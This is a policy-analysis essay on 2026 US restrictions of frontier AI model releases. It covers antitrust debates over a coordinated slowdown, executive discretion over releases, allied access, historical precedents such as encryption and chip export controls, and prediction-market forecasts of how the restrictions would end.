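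Government approval may also benefit developers after release. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked whether a developer that made a false safety claim but won government approval could still be liable for the damage. Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026) quotes him describing the framework as "allegedly voluntary and invite-only". If approval did offer some protection in court, companies that knew how to get it would have another advantage over those that didn't.

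In early September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The signatories included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but warned that showing the rest only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which regulated firms come to steer their regulator.

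Stan (2026) makes the same case about competition in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued the administration to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it.

The letter names no small developer that has lost business, and there may not be one yet. The framework concerns only the most capable models, which come almost entirely from companies that officials consulted. A start-up with a much weaker model has nothing to submit. The harm would come later, when a newcomer got close to a threshold it couldn't see. The White House could easily prevent this by publishing the framework document, which isn't classified.

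### A slowdown agreed among rivals

Critics see a joint slowdown by developers as a greater danger to competition. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that they fear a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate the leaders' power just as many others are trying to catch up.

Whether restricted access would concentrate power depends on who has to slow down. If a leader scores 100 on a test and gains 2 points a month, while a challenger scores 80 and gains 3, the challenger catches up in 20 months. If only the leader slows to 1 point a month, the challenger catches up in 10. If both are limited to 1 point a month, the challenger stays 20 points behind for as long as the limit lasts.

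An agreement that binds only the leading companies helps their challengers. A ceiling on capability, such as the limit on pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist suggested, would also let challengers catch up, because the leaders would have to stop at the ceiling. Limiting how fast all companies could improve their models would preserve the leaders' advantage, as would safety requirements that only rich companies could afford.

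Customers could be worse off even if challengers benefited. Rivals that agree to improve their models more slowly can each spend less on training and sell the same model for longer before a better one replaces it. Antitrust law exists largely to prevent this kind of agreement between competitors.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work on safety.

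The administration was hostile to the idea. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. In business, a moat is anything that keeps competitors away from a company's profits. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies. He doubted that companies could sincerely want more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

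Congress was divided over an antitrust exemption for AI companies. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had already tried to add one to the annual defence bill. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one for the most powerful companies in history.

On Friday 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini then sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their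 subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or even for an exemption.

Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* likewise describes the alleged offence as a public agreement to slow down. The statements are easy to prove because they were public, but the plaintiffs must also show that the companies made an agreement, since rivals may lawfully reach the same decision separately. The companies' conduct helps the defence, because OpenAI had started pausing some work in August, before the essay, and Anthropic announced a delay to its own next model in November. As far as public reporting shows, the court had not ruled on any of this by early December.

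Antitrust law treats different kinds of cooperation differently. If OpenAI tells Anthropic how a jailbreak works, neither company has to sell less or improve more slowly. If the two agree on a release date, customers lose the benefit of competition between them, even if the companies have a good reason. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) worries mainly that fear of antitrust scrutiny will discourage useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests and information sharing.

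Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, is less worried. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he or she thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests, because several existing legal routes offer some protection.

Hanley and Rao went further and called the request a trick. Their article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) proposes a structure for holding safety talks until Washington provides what they consider real leadership.

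In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities. One of the two starting positions it offered, which is close to Miller's view, was that no exemption is needed because existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. The experts also considered whether regulators should issue clearer guidance. Such guidance could specify which safety talks are lawful without giving companies general permission to slow down together.

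The White House has meanwhile brought the same rivals together. Leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed Trump's accord on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The promises don't cover release dates, so they carry much less antitrust risk than a slowdown would. They cost a company like Google almost nothing, but if Congress copied them into law without exempting small developers, as the accord's text allows for, the expense would be much harder for a start-up to bear.

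### What officials can do with the power to choose

The administration refused to let companies decide together how fast to go, but it kept its own power over who gets their models. The Center for American Progress argues that no president should hold this power alone. It imagines an election in which only one party gets early access, and a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which he or his family may have invested. Officials could also secretly demand changes to what a model will write about politics as a condition of release.

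These examples are hypothetical, but the government has already used several kinds of pressure against Anthropic. After the company and the Defense Department disagreed over the use of AI models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a first for an American company, and Anthropic sued. According to Chatham House, a national security directive on 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a week later.

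RUSI concludes that a company with such a label has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request. It also notes that Trump and other officials have favoured taking government stakes in AI companies, after the government acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel. A government that owned part of one developer while approving its competitors' releases would have a clear conflict of interest.

None of this proves that officials restricted Anthropic's models as punishment. The Center for American Progress concedes that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials also restricted OpenAI, which had a better relationship with them, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days. But they gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request, and there is no published standard that outsiders can use to judge whether that difference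 was fair.

Classified tests hide the standard from rivals, journalists and most voters, so they can't check whether officials treat friends and critics alike. The tests may still answer Dean Ball's complaint that even officials didn't know what a developer had to do to pass.

RUSI contrasts the American arrangement with the EU's, under which the AI Office can also demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. The office gets those powers from two published articles of the EU AI Act, which companies can read before they build anything.

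Two writers at Cato object from the other side of politics. Londoño (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, But What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to penalise AI companies endangers constitutionally protected expression because it has few clear limits. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make officials comfortable using emergency powers before an emergency happens. Cato and the Center for American Progress agree on what is wrong with the present system, but Cato wants tighter limits on the state, while the Center would give the president a clear power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

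The best answer to both is that someone was always going to choose who got access, and before the government stepped in, a few executives did. Anthropic alone picked Glasswing's first members, and a hospital or bank that it left out had nowhere to appeal. The Trump allies who called in May for government approval of powerful models made the same point. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that they objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports their view that no private corporation should have unchecked power to release untested systems.

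Voters can remove a president, Congress can question his officials and courts can overrule them, but nobody outside Anthropic can do the same to its chief executive. This is a strong argument for public authority over dangerous models. It is a much weaker argument for the authority that exists now, because officials have taken over part of the companies' power without accepting most of the checks that make government power easier to trust. The June order gives companies no right to enforce it in court, and the White House hasn't published the framework.

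Release restrictions are also a poor way to limit private power, because a developer can keep using a model whose release officials have delayed. Outside audits of what developers do with their unreleased models would address that problem more directly.

### Countries that lost access overnight

Before 2026, European customers sometimes waited for American models, usually because of European rules. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each one reached the EU or the UK later than the United States or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

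| Finding | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| The same for Meta's models alone | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay to the model then ranked highest on Epoch AI's index | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release and attributed 56 of them, or 82%, mainly to regulation. Most of those 56 were due to data protection law, especially its rules on training on personal data. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed anything, though the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied.

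The researchers rightly call these attributions tentative, because a company that isn't ready to launch in Europe may prefer to blame European law. Even the longest delay to a top model was less serious than it looks, because developers in the EU could use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day.

Delays in reaching the EU and UK became rarer over the years, and no publicly released model arrived late in the first five months of 2026. But developers offered several other models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to selected organisations. After the June directive, GovAI concluded that American national security policy might now limit European access more than European regulation does.

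For European governments, the June directive is a worse kind of barrier than data protection law. If data protection law delays a model, the company can comply or Parliament can change the law. Europeans had no vote on the directive and no warning of it. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. Cyber defenders working for partners abroad also lost access.

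Allied leaders tried to regain access through diplomacy. At the G7 summit in Evian, governments discussed a scheme for giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. European leaders met Trump, Amodei and the heads of other AI companies there, but according to RUSI they didn't discuss the directive itself and the meeting was inconclusive. Chatham House expects a trusted-partner scheme to increase fears of a gap in cybersecurity, because it would help the countries it includes and leave the rest further behind.

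American officials can reply that they have a duty to keep a powerful hacking tool from hostile governments, and that allies soon regained most of their access. Fable 5 was available worldwide again after 19 days. Britain's AI Security Institute has since tested both Astra models, so at least one ally's experts can still examine the strongest American systems. These are real concessions, but each required the United States to consent, or at least not to object.

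The June cut-off strengthened the case for models that the US government can't cut off. RUSI describes a European package on "technological sovereignty" that includes a law to expand the computing infrastructure behind frontier AI. It also describes a British industry coalition, including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Such plans take more than a few days to prepare, so the directive can't have caused them, but it gave their supporters a good example to cite.

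These projects seem unlikely to match American models, since most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. RUSI itself questions whether sovereignty at this level would mean real independence. Many poorer countries are building on open-weight models instead, which is cheaper. Singapore's national programme also uses one, Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Countries that build on these Chinese models depend on China for future versions, though nobody can take back the weights they already have.

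American suppliers can also try to reassure foreign customers by contract. After Trump's 2025 tariffs, Microsoft promised Europeans that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. Such a promise offers some protection against an order that takes weeks to come into force, but it would have done little on 12 June, when Anthropic had to act immediately and switched off both models before any judge could review the order.

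### What would remain if the restrictions ended

Cheaper and downloadable models limit how long any partner can profit from early access. A small company that didn't get access to Mythos 5 in June could download a model with about the same hacking ability in November, if it could pay for the machines to run it. Wider release after a review usually ends the partners' advantage sooner.

These forces apply to last year's abilities, and somebody always has the newest model first. A partner that fixed its software early, won a contract or trained its staff on the model keeps those gains after everyone else gets access. But the largest technology companies already had more money, customers and computing power than their rivals, and early access added a little to advantages that would have lasted anyway.

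Foreign distrust will probably outlast the restrictions by years. A ministry that has moved to an open model or paid for a national one won't switch back just because Trump revokes an order. Over time this would reduce American power by giving other countries more suppliers.

The president's power over releases is likely to last longest, because cheaper models don't weaken it and lifting a restriction doesn't remove it. If Trump revoked the June order tomorrow, the Commerce Department could still send a developer another confidential letter, and every developer would remember what the first one did. Congress could limit that power by law, and a court could limit it in the lawsuit over the June directive, although judges may decide there is little left to rule on now that the government has withdrawn the controls.

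## What became of earlier controls on technology

The lawsuit over the June directive could end without a final ruling, as an earlier challenge to US export controls did. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the controls on encryption software violated the right to free speech. The government relaxed the controls and then persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide.

The encryption controls are the closest precedent for the 2026 restrictions, and commercial pressure undid most of them. US controls on AI chips have remained in place since 2022, although officials keep changing them. OpenAI's limits on its GPT-2 model lasted nine months. Federal rules on nuclear secrets have lasted 80 years, and federal rules on aircraft safety have lasted 100.

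### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so only someone with the key can read it. After the Second World War its users were mostly soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the US government classed it as a munition. An exporter needed a State Department licence that named the product and the customer, and the NSA advised on whether to grant it. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that the munitions law, unlike the law on civilian goods, didn't require officials to consider whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere.

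In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. Businesses came to need encryption as computers began to exchange payments and private data. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Susan Landau (2005) explain that officials never seriously sought a law against strong encryption at home, because export controls had much of the same effect. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making a stronger version just for Americans was expensive, so Americans often got the version weak enough to export.

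Officials measured the strength of encryption by the length of the key in bits, or binary digits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a software company, to approve products quickly if their keys had no more than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. A 56-bit key would have taken it about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as long, or more than 5,000 years.

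Officials also tried to allow stronger encryption while keeping their own access to messages. The Clipper Chip of 1993 would have scrambled phone calls while the government kept a copy of each chip's key. Few people wanted it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in it.

### Why the encryption controls gave way

The commercial argument against the controls was much like the one against the 2026 restrictions. The Economic Strategy Institute projected in 1998 that the controls would cost the United States $35 billion to $95 billion over five years (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015). A 1999 George Washington University report found that more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or distributed encryption products, and that these were on average about as good as American ones.

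These accounts come from the winning side, since Diffie opposed the controls and Kehl and her co-authors worked for a group that campaigned for strong encryption. But Diffie and Landau give a good reason why the controls still helped spies after foreign products appeared. An eavesdropping system has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, and even weak encryption interferes with that if enough people use it. Delaying the spread of encryption therefore helped the NSA, just as delaying a hacking model can help defenders.

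The government gave way in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. This changed less than it seemed to, because the licensing staff moved too and the Justice Department gained a vote. The new rules also let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a "key recovery" system, which would let police obtain the keys. In September 1998 the government dropped this condition, but by then customers wanted 128-bit products.

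A bill in Congress to relax export controls on encryption, first introduced in March 1996, eventually had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority but 32 short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. On 16 September 1999, with the bill heading for a vote, the White House announced that it would make similar changes by regulation. Diffie and Landau think the White House did this to avoid losing control of the policy to Congress.

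The 1992 deal was the first real concession to industry. The new rules relaxing the controls came out on 14 January 2000, nearly eight years after that deal and just under four years after the first bill in Congress.

Under the 2000 rules, a company submitted a retail product for a single review and could ship it after 30 days if it heard nothing, whatever the length of its encryption key. Officials could ask for more time, and exports to some government customers and to seven countries remained restricted. In July 2000 the government dropped the wait for exports to the European Union and several other countries because the EU was easing its own trade restrictions.

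This is close to where the 2026 framework started, with a government review of up to 30 days and then wider sale. The encryption case therefore supports the forecast that pressure will undo bans and long delays, but it suggests that a short review can survive. The opposition weakened once businesses had what they wanted. CCIA (2000), a computer industry association, called the rules "truly a sea change". The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) reports that privacy groups still worried about government surveillance.

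### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and argued that the government couldn't make him get a licence first. Under the same rules, the State Department in 1994 let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code.

A district judge agreed with him in 1996 and again in August 1997, after the move to the Commerce Department, and the appeals court upheld her decision on 6 May 1999 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Judge Fletcher wrote for the appeals court that the rules "vest boundless discretion in government officials" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. On 30 September, two weeks after the White House had promised to relax the controls, the court withdrew that opinion so that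 a larger panel could hear the case (Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*). The larger panel never heard it, and once the new rules were out, the court granted the government's request to declare the case moot.

It is hard to say how much the case contributed to the policy change. Diffie and Landau also mention the internet, freely shared software, European anger at American spying, the government's wish to buy ordinary commercial products, and Vice President Al Gore's need for Silicon Valley's support in his presidential campaign.

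Fletcher's complaint about discretion fits the 2026 process well, since nobody has published the criteria for approving a partner. Her free speech argument fits less well. Courts in the encryption cases split mainly over whether they saw code as expression or as a working tool. People read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way, and Anthropic doesn't publish its weights anyway. Bernstein's argument could be more useful to a developer whom officials stopped from publishing open weights than to Anthropic.

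### Four years of changing chip controls

The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed just within the limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia's H800 exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 600, and DeepSeek used it for a language model. Commerce tightened the limits in 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new ones.

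In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partner countries could buy chips without a licence. Most other countries faced a cap on the total computing power they could import. The US government would normally refuse exports to China, Russia and North Korea. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

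In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, but an announcement can't repeal a regulation. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Commerce formally removed most of the rule, including the category for model weights, only on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That category was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June.

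Policy on chip sales to China changed direction even more often. The administration stopped sales of the H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it approved the sales on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports.

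On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, this time for a 25% share. Under a January rule, officials reviewed sales case by case instead of normally refusing them. The government now collected its share as a tariff on chips entering the United States on their way to foreign customers, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026).

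By then Beijing was also restricting imports. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

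Two days later, Washington tightened its own controls. Under the November rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned companies. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

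As of December 2026, the law allows some H200 sales that the Biden administration would have refused, but Nvidia isn't making those sales, and Chinese companies have fewer ways to rent American chips abroad. The controls may tighten further. On 3 December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of chips into China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

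### Did the chip controls slow China?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of tightening controls did not give the United States a lasting lead. The gap narrowed, and they think this may be because the controls forced Chinese companies to develop cheaper methods and give their models away. Kozlowskyj (2026) takes the opposite view in *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, warning that H200 sales could erase a decisive American advantage. She reports that Chinese firms had ordered more than two million of the chips.

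China might have caught up faster without the controls, so a narrowing gap doesn't show that they failed. The controls also had many loopholes. The Congressional Research Service describes companies that stockpiled chips before the rules took effect, rented them in other countries or bought them through firms that the US government hadn't listed. China's government set a goal of self-reliance for its chip industry in 2014, years before the controls, which weakens the claim that they pushed China towards it.

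The chip controls probably left Chinese developers with less computing power, given how many H200s they ordered when they could. It is much less clear how much this held back their models, which are now months behind the American ones. The controls have lasted four years without anyone settling whether they work, which matters for understanding what makes a control last.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading text in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. By then others had published a copy of similar size, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

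Like OpenAI's limits on GPT-2, Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview began as a voluntary choice that the company could drop at any time. But Anthropic had better evidence of danger than OpenAI did, and because it hosts the model, it can keep limiting access for as long as it likes. OpenAI couldn't do that once GPT-2's weights were public.

### Nuclear secrets and aircraft

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen working alone. Lawyers call such information "born classified". In the 1970s the government tried and failed to get similar control over cryptography research. A committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication.

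Diffie and Landau note that no court has ruled on whether the nuclear rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a similar account appeared elsewhere. Diffie and Landau think it would have lost. If so, the government kept its power by avoiding a judgment, as it did 20 years later with Bernstein.

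Nuclear secrecy survived the Soviet Union's first bomb test in 1949, partly because American companies could not lawfully sell bomb designs abroad and so had no foreign sales to lose. It also helped that a design is useless without enriched uranium or plutonium. By contrast, someone who downloads a model's weights needs only computers, which can be bought or rented.

Aircraft certification began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Manufacturers and airlines supported federal rules because crashes were frightening passengers away. Today the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks each new design against published standards. Foreign aircraft need its approval too, so the rules don't give foreign manufacturers an advantage in the American market. After the FAA approves a design, the manufacturer chooses its customers.

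Aircraft certification has survived serious failures. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the plane in March 2019 and let it fly again 20 months later. The FAA had relied heavily on Boeing's employees to check the design. Congress responded by tightening the FAA's supervision, and nobody proposed ending certification.

Amodei has aviation-style regulation in mind for AI, but it would be hard to copy. Certifying a new airliner takes years, while rivals can match a frontier AI model within months. Engineers also know a great deal about why planes crash, whereas attackers who use AI for hacking change their methods.

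### What the lasting controls have in common

| Control | Legal basis | Visibility of harm | Foreign availability | Firms affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Arms export law, then Commerce regulations | Low; losses to spying were secret | High by the late 1990s | Much of the computer industry | About 50 years; relaxed in 2000 |
| AI chip exports | Commerce regulations | Low and disputed | Limited; Chinese chips are weaker | A few chip designers and many data centres | Since 2022, with repeated changes |
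| GPT-2 | None; OpenAI's choice | Low; mostly feared | A copy within months | One | Nine months |
| Nuclear information | Atomic Energy Act | Very high | Rival governments, but no open market | Few, mostly government contractors | 80 years so far |
| Aircraft certification | Acts of Congress and published standards | High; crashes are public | High, but imports need approval too | All aircraft makers | 100 years so far |
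| 2026 AI restrictions | Company choice, requests, one export directive and a voluntary framework | Growing, but no disaster yet | Months behind | About five frontier developers | Eight months so far |

The clearest difference between the earlier controls is how visible the harm was. Everyone knew what a nuclear bomb or a plane crash could do, so few politicians wanted to be responsible for loosening the rules. Encryption controls were harder to defend because the NSA couldn't reveal which messages it would no longer be able to read. Tests have shown what AI models could do to a company's network, but most voters have not yet seen such an attack.

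The availability of a technology abroad weakens controls mainly by costing domestic companies sales. It did little to weaken nuclear secrecy, and aircraft rules deal with it by covering imports. It was a much greater problem for encryption controls, because American companies were losing customers to foreign competitors that didn't have to follow the rules. The 2026 restrictions have the same weakness, although a delay of a few weeks costs companies far less than a permanent ban.

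The number of firms in an industry is a poor guide to whether controls on it will last. Few companies make advanced AI chips, yet the decision to allow H200 sales followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. A statute doesn't guarantee that controls will last either, because the encryption controls rested on a law that let the president relax them without asking Congress. A president cannot change the basic rule in the nuclear and aviation laws, but the 2026 restrictions have no comparable protection.

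The chip controls most resemble the 2026 limits in how they work. In both cases, the same department and the same president make sudden changes under powers that stay in place. This suggests that individual limits on AI models will keep changing while the government keeps its ability to impose new ones. But chips are easier to control than software because they are physical goods that officials can count and customs officers can stop.

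These five cases can't give a reliable estimate of how often such controls last, because the share is 40% or 80% depending on what counts as lasting. Two of the five, nuclear secrecy and aircraft certification, kept their original restrictions largely intact. The count rises to four if the government only has to keep some power to review or restrict, since officials kept a review of encryption exports and still control chips.

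Even two out of five would be weak evidence of how often controls last. If these five were random draws from a large set of controls, the true share that lasted could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. They aren't random, because people remember controls that caused a famous fight or lasted for generations and forget the many that lapsed quietly. They also aren't independent, since the encryption and chip controls came partly from the same department. The two that lasted longest involved both visible harm and a firm statute, so they can't show whether either alone would have been enough.

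## Why forecasts of the rules are so uncertain

Five past controls are too few to show how often such rules last, but some forecasts about the 2026 restrictions themselves can now be checked. The most detailed come from prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 26 cents means that traders give the event roughly a 26% chance. In June, many traders bet on when Claude Fable 5 would return.

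### What traders expected in June

In late June, Mowshowitz reported that traders gave a 14% chance that the government would rescind its ban on foreign users by 30 June, and a 26% chance that Americans would have Fable 5 back by then. From the difference, he inferred a 12% chance that Anthropic would introduce identity checks, which would let it serve Americans while still keeping foreigners out. He thought identity checks also accounted for most of the 50% chance of a return in July.

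By subtracting, Mowshowitz in effect assumed that Americans were certain to have the model back by 30 June if the government lifted the ban by then. Without that assumption, the 12 points are the chance that Americans get access while the ban continues, minus the chance that the ban ends but Americans still lack access on 30 June. If the second chance was 3%, the first was 15%.

But the ban did end while Americans were still waiting. On 30 June, in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day. The event priced at 14% happened, and the one priced at 26% missed its deadline by a day. There was also reason to doubt that identity checks would come so soon, since FutureSearch (2026) had pointed out on 20 June that Anthropic's new policy on verifying users would take effect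 only around 8 July.

The table also includes some earlier prices. CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) recorded the Polymarket price for 16 June, and Kalshi, a rival prediction market, published its own price on 17 June. The 78% comes from Manifold (2026), where people bet with play money.

| Date in June | Event | Price | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
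| 16 June | Government rescinds the foreign ban by 30 June | 49% | It did |
| 17 June | Fable 5 returns before 1 July | 57% | It returned on 1 July |
| 17 June | Fable 5 returns before 17 July | 75% | It did |
| Mid-June | Public access returns by 31 July, foreigners included | 78% | It did |
| Late June | Government rescinds the foreign ban by 30 June | 14% | It did |
| Late June | Americans have Fable 5 back by 30 June | 26% | They got it a day later |

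Traders were right that the model would probably return by mid-July, but they were poor at predicting the week. An event with a 14% chance should still happen about one time in seven, so that price alone doesn't prove them wrong. The price's fall from 49% to 14% is more worrying, because the government was moving towards lifting the ban at the time. Axios reported that by 27 June insiders expected the limits to be lifted as soon as the following week, so people close to the talks apparently knew something that most traders didn't.

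These markets were also small. CryptoSlate counted 93 traders and about $12,650 in bets on the foreign ban. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* shows a price of 41% on 24 June, after only $40 of trading in a day. The same evening, the price for a return by 1 July was 65%, up 37 points in 24 hours. A day later it had fallen to about 30%, according to FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026).

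FutureSearch made its own forecast with AI tools and graded it afterwards. Its median date for Americans to regain access was 9 July, eight days after they did. Its forecast for foreign customers was much less accurate. It gave them a 5% chance of access by 1 July and a median date in spring 2027, but they got the model back on 1 July, the same day as Americans. Like Mowshowitz, FutureSearch had reasoned that an order against foreigners would let Americans regain access first.

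FutureSearch also had to guess why the government had acted. It gave a 52% probability to political leverage over Anthropic, 30% to a real worry about foreign access, 10% to an honest mistake and 8% to a model that was dangerous in anyone's hands. The government's later decision doesn't show which explanation was right, so even a good guess about the date may have been based on a wrong one.

### Forecasts about the wider policy

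On the forecasting site Metaculus, people estimate probabilities without betting money. In late October 2025, users' combined forecast gave an 18% chance that the US would enact export controls for some generative AI software before 2026 (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023, *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*). On a related question, they gave just a 1.9% chance that the US would restrict foreign access to some generative AI programming interfaces by the same deadline. The June directive restricted such access less than six months after that deadline.

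In October 2025, Metaculus users also gave a 10% chance that the US government would have a formal veto over deploying frontier models before 2028. They gave a 25% chance to a federal law, regulation or executive order requiring safety checks before 20 January 2029. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* showed a 44% chance of a licensing requirement by 2028. Requiring a licence to develop a model is usually stricter than having a veto over its release, so it is odd that the licence was given four times the probability. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April may explain part of the difference, and the two sites have different users.

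In mid-June, traders on Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026) gave a 52% chance that another US model would face a new binding restriction by the end of 2026. FutureSearch gave only a 12% chance that another leading developer would face an order comparable to the Fable 5 order in the same period. Much of the difference comes from the wording of the questions, since Manifold's would count even a rule that barred a single model from a single country.

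The government next asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, less than two weeks after the directive. A request isn't binding, so it counted under neither question. Someone who was confident that no second order would follow could have been right about both questions and still been surprised by the restriction.

A similar problem affected an expert panel's forecasts of when a government would first restrict a model's release. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the June directive didn't count because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were already out. Panel members who expected a restriction only much later had argued that companies' own restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release.

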